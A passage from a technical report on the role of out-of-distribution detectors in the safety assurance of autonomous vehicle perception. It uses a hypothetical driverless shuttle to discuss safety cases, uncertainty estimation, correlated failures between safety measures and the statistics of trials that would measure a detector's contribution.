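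Hardware is another limit. Manufacturers can update a car's software over the air, but installing new sensors or processors requires a visit to a workshop, if it is possible at all. A detector that runs in shadow mode has to share the car's existing computer with the driving software.

After an update, engineers have to repeat tests and revise the safety argument. The interviewees found it hard to trace each safety requirement to its evidence, which is often spread across several tools. Some countries' approval rules may also forbid certain changes to a vehicle after it is sold.

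The interview study can't show how common each obstacle is, because it had only eight interviewees, all chosen from the team's own contacts. It also contains no measurements of a detector. It does suggest that outsiders see so few figures partly because car makers regard their methods for making fast and safe updates as a competitive advantage. The newer review by Nouri and colleagues groups the problems in the literature into 11 clusters and finds that several remain open.

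## Combining the detector with other methods

A vehicle has several safeguards against perception errors, and an OoD detector contributes only by catching errors that the others miss. The shuttle also has radar, a rain sensor, a map of its streets, and software that tracks people across frames. Which of these helps depends on why the network failed.

### Five sources of uncertainty

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) sorts the uncertainty about a network into three layers: the trained model, the data, and the description of the task and its surroundings. The layers come from *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023). How far an accuracy figure can be trusted depends on the quality of the test images, which in turn depends on how well the description covers what the network has to handle. Once the vehicle is driving,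 poor sensor input and use outside the operational design domain (ODD) are two more sources of uncertainty.

An unclear task description can make labels inconsistent. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that finds railway tracks in camera images. One person labelling the training images might mark only the metal rails, while another marks the entire track structure. The shuttle's labellers could disagree in the same way about whether someone on a mobility scooter is a pedestrian. Developers can settle this with a labelling guide but not with an OoD detector.

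Even with a clear task, the data can have gaps. A coverage analysis lists the conditions in the ODD and checks which combinations appear in the data. Herd and Burton give a small example with seven conditions: time of day, haze, road surface, sky, rain, reflections and shadows. The listed values allow 960 combinations of all seven conditions but only 167 pairs, such as rain at night, so a team could realistically cover every pair. But a dataset could contain all 167 pairs and no rain canopy, because the list doesn't include what people wear or ride. An OoD detector is most useful for gaps like this, since nobody has to think of the canopy in advance.

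The trained network can also fail on things that the data cover well. Engineers can look for such weaknesses with robustness tests, which measure performance in fog, in glare or with dust on the lens. Schnitzer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each condition, so good results in sunshine can't make up for bad ones in fog. At run time, it can help to have calibrated confidence, where, for example, about 90% of the outputs with a confidence of 90% are right. However, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that calibration holds relative to the training data and breaks down on inputs that differ too much from them. An engineer who relies on confidence therefore has a reason to add an OoD detector. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that confidence-based measures also assume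 the vehicle has a safe backup whenever confidence is low.

Redundant sensors are the main remedy for poor sensor input, because low sun that blinds the camera doesn't affect radar. Tracking over time also helps, because once the network has found the scooter rider, the planner can assume the person is still there during the next eight frames. Tracking can't recover someone the network never found. An OoD detector may flag a dirty lens if the training images were all clean, but it may treat dirty-lens images as familiar if engineers added them to the training data to make the network more robust.

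The shuttle can check for use outside the ODD by comparing its position with the map and reading the rain sensor. Plausibility checks use similar information, for example to reject a "pedestrian" ten metres tall.

| Source of uncertainty | Main methods | What an OoD detector adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear specification | Precise definitions, labelling guides | Nothing directly, though recorded alarms can reveal cases that the definitions left out |
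| Gaps in the data | Coverage analysis, more data | A warning about things nobody listed, if their features look unusual |
| Limits of the trained model | Robustness tests, calibrated confidence, plausibility checks, tracking | Little when the network fails on familiar inputs |
| Poor sensor input | Redundant sensors, tracking, robustness tests | A warning if the training images lacked this kind of degradation |
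| Use outside the ODD | Position, map and weather checks | A backup for conditions that no other sensor measures |

### Four kinds of evidence in one safety case

A safety case has to join the evidence from all these methods into an argument for one requirement. Herd and Burton write the requirement as a contract. If the assumptions $A$ hold for an input $i$, the output of the model $M$ must satisfy the guarantee $G$. No network manages this every time, so the contract sets a minimum share $AC$, with each input weighted by its probability $P(i)$ in the ODD:

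$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\wedge G(i,M(i))}P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)}P(i)}\ \ge\ AC$$

For the shuttle, $A$ could stand for approved streets, permitted rain and a clean lens, and $G$ for finding every person within braking distance. Nobody knows $P(i)$, so engineers replace the fraction with a success rate on test images and then have to argue that this rate is close to the fraction.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), by Simon Burton, uses four categories of evidence for such an argument. Applied to the shuttle, they could look like this:

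- a measured failure rate, such as the share of people that the network misses in the test images
- tests for weaknesses that would make this rate misleading, such as a sharp rise in misses when rain blurs the picture
- evidence that measures during development worked, for example that new recordings closed a gap in coverage
- evidence that measures at run time work, including the OoD detector and its fallback.

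These categories complement each other by addressing different stages between cause and harm. Development measures remove causes such as missing images. Tests for weaknesses look for the problems that remain in the network, and run-time measures keep those problems from leading to a collision. The measured failure rate provides the argument's quantitative evidence, but the other evidence is still needed because a test set covers so little of the ODD.

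Engineers could report how well an OoD detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and show that the data behind it are sufficient, without showing how it affects hazardous failures. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how metrics for machine learning relate to safety requirements and how to choose target values. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* places the responsibility on researchers to show that a new method reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures.

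### The five-part argument for a driverless train

The German research project safe.trAIn has worked through the same problem for a driverless regional train. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes its aim as a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection on open railway lines. According to Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, the argument has five pillars:

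1. development processes tailored to perception
2. unconventional redundancy in the system's architecture
3. sufficient understanding of what causes the system's behaviour
4. tests with real and simulated data
5. safety monitoring in operation, with methods such as OoD detection.

OoD detection is thus one example within one pillar. The second pillar also deals with errors that remain after training. Thomas and Conrad's architectural measures include pairing a learned component with a conventional one, combining the outputs of dissimilar networks by vote, and checking outputs against maps, satellite positioning and wheel measurements.

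Schnitzer and colleagues show how the project breaks down each general concern, such as "lack of robustness", into goals and gives every goal a testable requirement that is either met or not. One of these requirements uses a technique from OoD detection before the train runs. The developers compare the network's internal activations on simulated and real images, and if the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, they treat the simulated images as questionable. The paper leaves this threshold and the others for a team of safety, AI and railway experts to set.

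The project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, so the system may fail in one in 100 situations where it has to act. If the network alone missed 5% of obstacles, the other measures would have to catch four in five of those misses. The target is not suitable for the shuttle, because people step into its path far more often than into a train's. If someone did so once an hour, a 1% failure rate would mean a hazardous failure every 100 hours.

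The performance of human drivers is also of little use in setting the target. Thomas and Conrad cite research which found that train drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they have little chance to detect the obstacles and react in time.

### How an uncertainty wrapper combines its estimates

An uncertainty wrapper is software around the network that estimates the probability that each output is wrong. It combines several sources of uncertainty into this one number while the vehicle is driving. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed the idea.

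*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the wrapper separates three sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty about model fit comes from errors the network makes even under good conditions, and developers estimate it through testing. Uncertainty about input quality comes from conditions such as rain or darkness. Uncertainty about scope comes from the possibility that the vehicle is using the network somewhere it was not meant to work.

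*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) attributes any uncertainty that remains in a test situation after accounting for model fit to data quality. If the shuttle's network misses 0.5% of people in clear images and 4% in rain at dusk, the additional 3.5 percentage points come from data quality.

The wrapper estimates this at run time with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes how each leaf, or end point of the tree, represents one part of the application scope and has its own uncertainty. In the shuttle's tree, the first question might be whether it is raining and the next whether it is dark. A separate model estimates the probability that the shuttle has left its scope, for example from its GPS position.

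Suppose the leaf for rain at dusk gives an error probability $u_q$ of 4%, and the scope model gives a 1% probability $u_s$ that the shuttle is out of scope. If every output outside the scope counts as wrong, the combined uncertainty is

$$u=1-(1-u_q)(1-u_s)=1-0.96\times0.99\approx5\%$$

The estimate from a tree of this kind jumps at the tree's thresholds. If the tree splits on whether rain exceeds 5 mm an hour, the estimate can change abruptly between 4.9 and 5.1 mm an hour, even though the images look the same.

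It is also hard to tell whether an estimate is right. If the network misses somebody after the wrapper gave a 4% error probability, the wrapper may still have been correct. Only many estimates together can be tested. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), which extends the wrapper to series of inputs, uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and what happened. It splits into three parts:

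$$\text{Brier score}=\text{variance}-\text{resolution}+\text{unreliability}$$

The variance depends only on the network's error rate. Resolution measures how far the estimates for different situations differ from the average, and unreliability measures how far they differ from the observed error rates. Suppose the network is wrong 10% of the time. A wrapper that always estimates 10% has no unreliability, but it doesn't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones, and its score is 0.09. A wrapper that correctly estimates 2% for half of the cases and 18% for the other half has a resolution of 0.0064, which lowers the score to 0.0836. For a safety case, the important part of unreliability is overconfidence, where the wrapper underestimates the error rate.

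An OoD detector might flag the canopied scooter, but the wrapper would give it the same 4% estimate as any other person in rain at dusk, because its tree doesn't include canopies as a factor. The wrapper's advantage is that each estimate belongs to a named situation, so engineers can test it there.

### Tests and run-time checks in one calculation

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same separation to calculate whether a network meets a numerical target. In its example, a network detects stop signs on German roads, and the probability that it misses one without a warning must be below 0.2%, at a confidence level of 99.99%.

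Let $p$ be the network's miss rate within its scope and $o$ the probability that the vehicle is outside that scope. A monitor catches a share $d$ of the misses within the scope, and a scope check catches a share $g$ of the uses outside it. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst for everything outside the scope and count each undetected case as a failure. Apart from a negligible term, their formula for the upper limit on the failure rate is

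$$p(1-o)(1-d)+o(1-g)$$

They set $o$ at 0.05%, based on fleet data and expert estimates. The monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence a sample this small supports only $d=30\%$. GPS recognises 99% of the cases in which the car is outside Germany. These make up half of the out-of-scope cases, so $g$ is 49.5%. The table shows the highest miss rate that the tests may then establish for the network, with perfect labels and with one wrong label in 1,000:

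| What the calculation includes | Perfect labels | One wrong label in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Tests and out-of-scope use | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| The same, with the monitor and GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The monitor and the GPS check together raise the permitted miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the wrong labels lower it by the same amount. Kläs and colleagues also make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a miss. A manufacturer might therefore gain as much from checking its labels as from adding both run-time measures.

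An OoD detector could enter this formula through $g$ or through $d$. Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to assign advanced detectors a value for $g$. Engineers can collect a representative sample of images from inside the scope, but not from everything outside it. They can therefore measure a detector's false alarm rate and compare the detector with others, but they can't measure its absolute detection rate. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence. With GPS, by contrast, the limits of the scope are known, and developers can estimate how often cars cross them.

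The objection is weaker for $d$, because engineers can collect the network's misses inside the ODD and count how many the detector flags. The canopied scooter counts as one of these misses, since the shuttle was on an approved street in permitted rain. But a sample of 200 misses might include none involving a canopy, and the measured $d$ would then reflect only how often the detector flags more ordinary failures.

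### Carrying doubt about a metric into the safety claim

A detection rate or miss rate is itself uncertain, and Herd and Burton use subjective logic to carry that uncertainty into the safety claim. Subjective logic represents an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $\delta$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ observations in favour of the claim and $s$ against it, they are

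$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad \delta=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 is a conventional weight that makes $u$ equal 1 when there is no evidence and shrink as observations accumulate. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over the true success rate.

Herd and Burton use the example of a network that recognises German traffic signs. It found 470 of the 480 construction signs in a test set, a recall of 98%. The opinion is therefore $b=470/482=0.975$, $\delta=0.021$ and $u=0.004$. The corresponding 95% range for the true recall is about 96.2% to 98.9%.

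They then discount this opinion by another about the network's calibration. If $B$ is the belief that the network is well calibrated, the new values are

$$b'=Bb,\qquad \delta'=B\delta,\qquad u'=1-b'-\delta'$$

Their formula gives $B=0.991$, so $b'=0.967$, $\delta'=0.021$ and $u'=0.013$. Uncertainty triples, and the lower end of the 95% range falls to about 94%. Herd and Burton also recommend assuming at most 94%, although their printed figures differ slightly. The paper gives too small a value for the uncertainty about calibration, and the ranges it calls 95% intervals are closer to 99% intervals.

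Data coverage has a much larger effect. When Herd and Burton further discount the result for a dataset that covers 99% of the required combinations, the lower end falls to 91%. At 90% coverage, it falls to 70%.

The discounting rule is the weak point. The network missed ten signs out of 480 regardless of how well its confidence was calibrated, so it isn't obvious that poor calibration should reduce trust in the recall. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. The 94% is best read as a cautious judgement whose steps readers can follow, since nobody has checked it against the network's performance on the road.

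The first step needs no such judgement, and it is useful for OoD detectors because hazardous failures are rare. If a detector catches 9 of 10 hazardous misses, the 95% range for its true detection rate is 59% to 98%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range is 83% to 94%. Reporting only 90% in a safety case would hide this difference.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to evidence from operation. Herd and colleagues ran a network that detects traffic cones at construction sites in the simulator CARLA. For every ten frames, the software counts those in which the network missed at least half of the nearby cones and updates the belief that the network performs well enough. Unlike in ordinary Bayesian updating, this belief is designed to rise slowly while there are no violations and drop at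 once when one occurs.

Their procedure counts a frame without cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would increase belief in the cone detector without testing it. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, and Herd and colleagues leave the correlation between them to future work. The true position of every cone is available in the simulator but not on a real vehicle. On the shuttle, engineers could use an OoD alarm in place of a known miss, but only if they had already measured how often the two coincide.

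### From the causes of a hazard to run-time confidence

A vehicle can estimate how much to trust its network from current conditions instead of counting failures. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes this for a self-parking car. The safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

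The method starts with the hazard, a failure to detect an object, and traces the events that lead to it and follow from it. Each event depends on conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). Rain, fog and lighting affect detection, while a wet surface affects braking. The events are arranged in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events cause the hazard. The tree is then turned into a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities.

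The Bayesian network also includes the completeness of the training data and the object detector's own uncertainty, measured by Monte Carlo dropout. Fog can therefore lower confidence in the detector more if its training data included few foggy images. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions. If it starts to rain, the software updates the rain variable and recalculates the confidence in the detector.

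This connects a run-time warning to the hazard analysis, which an OoD score alone does not do. Engineers could add the score as another variable, but they would then need a table of how often the network fails at each level of the score. That evidence is also missing elsewhere.

So far the proposal is a proof of concept in CARLA, with no figures for detected failures or avoided collisions. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulations can refine them. The refined ODD boundaries can be strange. If "fog" in the learned rules means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, one pair of rules puts a fast car in heavy rain inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better. An engineer would have to review such rules before a vehicle used them.

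The fault tree also multiplies the probabilities of events that must occur together. This is correct only if the events are independent, which is often not the case for safety measures.

### When two measures miss the same failures

Suppose the shuttle's radar catches 90% of the hazardous failures of the camera network, and so does the OoD detector. If the two are independent, the detector also catches 90% of what the radar misses, and only 1% of the failures get past both. If it catches only half of what the radar misses, 5% get past both, five times as many. Out of 100 failures, the second case looks like this:

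| | Radar catches it | Radar misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector catches it** | 85 | 5 |
| **Detector misses it** | 5 | 5 |

Each measure still catches 90 of the 100, so testing them separately would give the same results as in the independent case. Only testing both measures on the same failures can show the difference. As in Popov and Strigini's analysis of error checkers, the share that both miss is the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, here $0.1\times0.1+0.04=0.05$.

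Shared training data are a common cause of such overlap. If no training image shows a rain canopy, the network may not recognise the person underneath. A second network trained on the same images, even one with a different design, is likely to have the same gap. The networks in a deep ensemble also train on the same data, as Henne and colleagues describe. Their outputs can differ where the data are consistent with several answers, but the networks can also make the same mistake with the same confidence.

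An OoD detector should work best where the training data have gaps, but it can share some of the network's other weaknesses. If it uses the network's features and these don't distinguish a covered person from a covered motorcycle, the network misses the person and the detector doesn't flag the image as unusual. A separate autoencoder doesn't depend on those features, but it may still have learned from the same pictures of tarpaulins. A wet camera lens would also affect the input to both the network and the autoencoder.

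Using different sensors reduces the overlap in failures but does not remove it. A person who steps out from behind a parked van is hidden from both the camera and the lidar until they appear, when little time is left to react.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers have to look for causes that could disable both and for failures that could spread from one to the other. If they can show independence, they may treat the learned component as not safety-related, but the monitor must then meet the integrity level the component would have needed. For the shuttle, that could mean ASIL D for the OoD detector. A neural network detector would be no easier to verify at that level than the pedestrian network,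 so a conventional check on radar data is a better candidate for the monitor.

Because of this overlap, the value of a detector depends on which other methods the vehicle already uses. The detector in the table would catch 90 failures in 100 on a shuttle without radar, but on a shuttle with radar it would catch only five more than the radar alone, or nine more if the two are independent.

The harm from needless braking doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose a shuttle's camera network has $10^{-5}$ hazardous failures per hour, braking always works after an alarm, and the detector's unneeded alarms cause $10^{-6}$ hazardous events per hour. Without radar, the detector reduces the total from $10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, a fivefold improvement. If radar has already reduced the failures to $10^{-6}$, the detector halves them to $5\times10^{-7}$, but its unneeded alarms bring the total to $1.5\times10^{-6}$,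 which is 50% higher than with radar alone.

If the engineers only need to show that the whole shuttle meets its target, they can count the failures that get past all the measures together, without working out how much each measure contributes. To decide whether the detector is worth adding, they need to know its effect when the other measures are running, which requires trials that switch several measures on and off.

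## Experiments that would measure the contribution

No published trial appears to have counted hazardous events in a moving vehicle with and without OoD detection while the vehicle's other safety measures were in place. Researchers have asked for parts of such a trial. Henriksson wants tests on large fleets and evaluation on sequences of frames, and wants techniques demonstrated on automotive data before anyone recommends them. Hodge and colleagues ask for shared baselines, because a detector's score depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose. They also want studies of how a detector's failures affect the whole system.

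The programme proposed here combines these requests with methods from reliability engineering. Nobody has run it as a whole, and all the figures for the shuttle are invented.

### Fixing the requirement and the threshold

Before the first test, the engineers write down the version of the network, the detector's threshold, the number of suspicious frames that trigger an alarm, the fallback, and the result that would count as a success. For the shuttle, the detector might have to raise an alarm in time in at least 90% of the cases where the network's failure to detect a person creates a hazard, and cause at most one needless intervention per 1,000 hours. If the engineers chose the threshold after seeing the results, they could pick one that happened to suit the test scenes, and the detector would do worse on new scenes.

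They also need a rule for deciding whether an intervention was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one for a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. An intervention is correct if continuing would have violated a safety condition that the assessors specified in advance. They must judge this independently of the monitor's score. Each estimate covers a single "operational slice", such as dry daytime driving in a city at a narrow range of speeds. For the shuttle, rain at dusk would be a separate slice.

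### Choosing and weighting scenarios

Dangerous situations are usually far more common in lists of test scenarios than in ordinary driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that covering such a list does not show how much risk remains or when to stop testing. They propose multiplying the failure probability in each group of scenarios by how often that group occurs in operation, then adding up the results. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) includes a third factor for the harm a failure would cause.

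Applied to the detector, the sum is

$$\text{contribution per encounter}=\sum_i w_i\,h_i\,(c_i^{\text{off}}-c_i^{\text{on}})$$

where $w_i$ is the share of encounters that belong to group $i$, $h_i$ is the harm of a crash in that group, and $c_i$ is the crash probability with the detector off or on. In this example, every crash does the same harm:

| People crossing the road | Share of encounters | Crashes per 10,000 encounters, detector off | Detector on |
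|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, dry weather | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary clothes, heavy rain | 9.9% | 10 | 6 |
| Under canopies or in costumes | 0.1% | 2,000 | 400 |

If the engineers tested each group equally often and pooled the results, the detector would appear to prevent 80% of crashes. When the results are weighted by how often each group appears, it prevents 51%. If canopies and costumes were ten times rarer, it would prevent 27%. A manufacturer therefore needs data on how often unusual people appear as much as a good simulator.

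Multiplying the sum by the number of encounters per hour gives the difference between the two hazard rates. Component tests often omit this step. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their examples do not yet connect error rates per decision to risk per hour.

### Paired runs with several measures

The simulator runs each scenario twice from the same starting conditions, with the same random numbers for traffic and sensor noise. The alarm is connected to the brakes in only one of the two runs.

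Suppose 1,000 pairs of runs produce 100 crashes without the detector and 65 with it, because the detector prevents 40 and causes 5. The crash rate falls by 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that reduction is about 2.4 points if engineers treat the runs as two unrelated sets, but about 1.3 points if they treat them as pairs, because only the 45 pairs with different outcomes add to the uncertainty.

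A factorial design tests every combination of safety measures. With the detector, the radar and the tracking software each on or off, every scenario needs eight runs. The most important comparison is between the shuttle with all three on and the shuttle with only the detector off. If the detector adds little, the other runs show whether it is weak or the radar already catches the same failures.

Two further controls would be worth running. One replaces the detector with random alarms of the same number and length, because a shuttle that often slows down for no reason will also hit fewer people. If random alarms prevent 15 crashes and the detector prevents 40, only 25 of those 40 depend on what the detector recognises. The other removes the detector and lowers the confidence threshold at which the pedestrian network draws a box. If this prevents as many crashes with no more needless braking,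 the manufacturer doesn't need the detector.

### Scoring crashes and needless interventions

A trial must count needless interventions as well as crashes. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor that warned about every input would make the network safe but perform badly. The simulated traffic must also include vehicles behind the shuttle that can run into it.

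Needless interventions can also cause harm by removing safe options. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a drone that had to find an emergency landing place in 420 aerial images. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each candidate landing place was scored separately, but about a third when the score was based on where the drone finally landed, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good landing place when there was no other.

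The scenarios should also include conditions that are new but harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but many neural networks become uncertain there. For the shuttle, freshly painted house fronts could be a similar test.

The log has to record missed dangers and needless interventions separately. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many correct decisions a monitor needs after its first error before an assessor can return to 95% confidence in it. In one case, a monitor that made about $9\times10^{11}$ correct decisions before the error needs about $10^{13}$ after it, if the log separates the two kinds of error. An assessor who ignores the difference would calculate a number about a thousand times smaller and regain confidence much too early.

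### Confirmation outside the simulator

The engineers repeat some of the scenarios on a test track with dummies. They measure the time from the first frame that shows the dummy to the alarm, and from the alarm until the vehicle stops. They then compare these times and the share of runs that raised an alarm to the simulator's results.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) show how to make such a comparison statistically. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these data give only 83%. After improvements, the simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 (2.9%), which meets the requirement. They warn that agreement between the rates is weak evidence if failures are very rare, because a small road sample will usually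 contain none. Near misses and alarms are therefore better to compare than crashes.

Shadow mode then provides the number of needless alarms per hour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the stopping rule from ISO 21448 for a test drive without any hazardous behaviour. To show that a rate is below $A$ with a probability of error $\alpha$, the vehicle must cover a distance of $-\ln(\alpha)/A$. With hours instead of distance and 95% confidence, this is the earlier bound of about $3/T$, so the fleet needs about 3,000 hours without a needless intervention to show that such interventions occur less than once per 1,000 hours. A hundred shuttles could drive that in a few days. A detector with a true rate exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time, so the manufacturer should aim for a much lower rate. The routes must also cover the relevant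 hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, which is much harder to show than the number of hours.

These results apply to only one version of the network. The simulated runs are easy to repeat after an update, but if the engineers also retune the detector, they need to run a separate trial of the new threshold.

### How many failures the trial needs

If a detector catches a share $d$ of hazardous failures, and the failures are independent, the probability that it catches all of $n$ failures is $d^n$. To rule out a detection rate of $d$ or lower with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so

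$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln d}$$

For $d=0.9$, the smallest whole number is 29, and for $d=0.99$ it is 299. The table assumes one hazardous failure per 100,000 hours and vehicles that drive day and night:

| Detection rate to show | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss | Hours of driving with no miss | Time with 100 vehicles | Time with 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
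| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2.9 million | 3.3 years | 12 days |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 5.9 million | 6.7 years | 25 days |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 29.9 million | 34 years | 4 months |

Even a good detector can fail these tests. One that catches 99% of failures has only a 75% chance of catching 29 in a row. A detector that catches 95%, still above the required 90%, will pass less than a quarter of the time. A sensible plan therefore uses a larger sample and allows a few misses. Before the trial starts, the engineers must decide how many misses to allow.

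*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same formula to calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. At the study's average speed of 25 miles per hour, that is 11 million hours. Showing that the detector catches 99% of failures takes almost three times as long, because the fleet has to drive until 299 failures have occurred, whereas Kalra and Paddock's vehicles only have to avoid fatalities.

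*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) notes that 100 vehicles would need more than 12 years to complete the fatality test, but 10,000 vehicles would need only six weeks. A larger fleet would also shorten the test of the detector, but only if all the vehicles use the same network throughout and someone finds every failure, including those that triggered no alarm. If a manufacturer with 10,000 vehicles updated its network every month, it could show a detection rate of 90% before replacing each version, but not 99%.

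### Ways to reduce the number of hours

**Importance sampling** tests rare, dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in service, then corrects for the difference. If a scenario has probability $p(x)$ in service and $q(x)$ in the test, each result has weight $p(x)/q(x)$. In the canopy and costume example, random sampling would produce one crash in that group per 5,000 encounters with the detector off. If half of the tests come from the group, one test in ten ends in such a crash, and each crash counts as 0.002 of a crash. The correction requires the true frequencies. If canopies are ten times more common than the engineers think, their estimate for that group is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out crashes in any scenario that nobody included in the test.

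**Fault injection** produces failures on demand, for example by blurring images or deleting the network's bounding boxes. It works well for testing whether an alarm reaches the brakes in time. Using it to measure the detection rate assumes that the detector responds to artificial failures as it does to natural ones, and Popov and Strigini showed that this assumption is unsafe. Artificial failures may also be irrelevant in practice. Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

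**Staged novelty** experiments deliberately expose the vehicle to unfamiliar things. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) did this for an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator by increasing the rain. The detector responded in less than a second and raised very few false alarms. But varying the rain tests only one kind of novelty, and the results apply to another kind, such as a canopied scooter, only if the detector responds to it in the same way.

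Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the required driving by including what engineers already have reason to believe about a vehicle's safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a vehicle meets its design target. Many probability distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. For Kalra and Paddock's fatality test, 90% confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers reduces the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million. With only 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

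The same formula works for the detector. Suppose the target is to miss at most one failure in 1,000, and the claim to prove is that the detector misses at most one in 100:

| Initial confidence that the detector meets its target | Failures needed with no miss, for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

The first row requires 83 failures, compared with 299 in the standard calculation, but benchmark results give little reason for 90% confidence in such a demanding target. A single miss would also undo the saving. If the engineers regard a miss rate of one in 100,000 as the lowest possible, one miss raises the requirement to about 760 failures.

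Zhao and colleagues (2020) also calculate how much evidence carries over to a new version of a vehicle. After 69 million miles without a fatality, the updated vehicle needs no further test miles if the engineers are certain it is at least as safe as the old one. If they are 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the original test. Even 80% confidence may be too high for a detector, since a monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations caught a smaller share of crashes after the driving network improved.

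Both calculations assume that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad find that when an assessor doubts this, confidence in the monitor first rises as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls. It falls because a very long run without errors can also mean that conditions have stayed easy, as they would for the shuttle during a month of dry weather.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

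Some detectors come with a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, which guarantees with confidence $1-\delta$ that the error rate is at most $\epsilon$. The sample-size calculation is a simple example, since a detector that catches all of 299 independent failures has a bound with $\epsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$. The bound applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the test cases, a limit that *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) states for its own guarantees. The paper suggests reweighting the examples when the distribution changes, but the weights are usually unknown, and the bound must also account for any error in estimating them.

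Conformal prediction limits the false alarm rate. The engineers set aside $N$ familiar images that they did not use for training and compute their scores. For a new image, they calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of stored scores at least as high as the new one}}{N+1}$$

and raise an alarm if $p\le\epsilon$. If the new image is familiar and could equally well have been one of the stored images, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\epsilon$. A rate of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 stored images. Consecutive video frames are too alike to meet the condition.

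This guarantee does not cover the detection rate. A detector that ignored its input and raised alarms at random with probability $\epsilon$ would also satisfy it. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a conformal method and warns that its neural networks' error may differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

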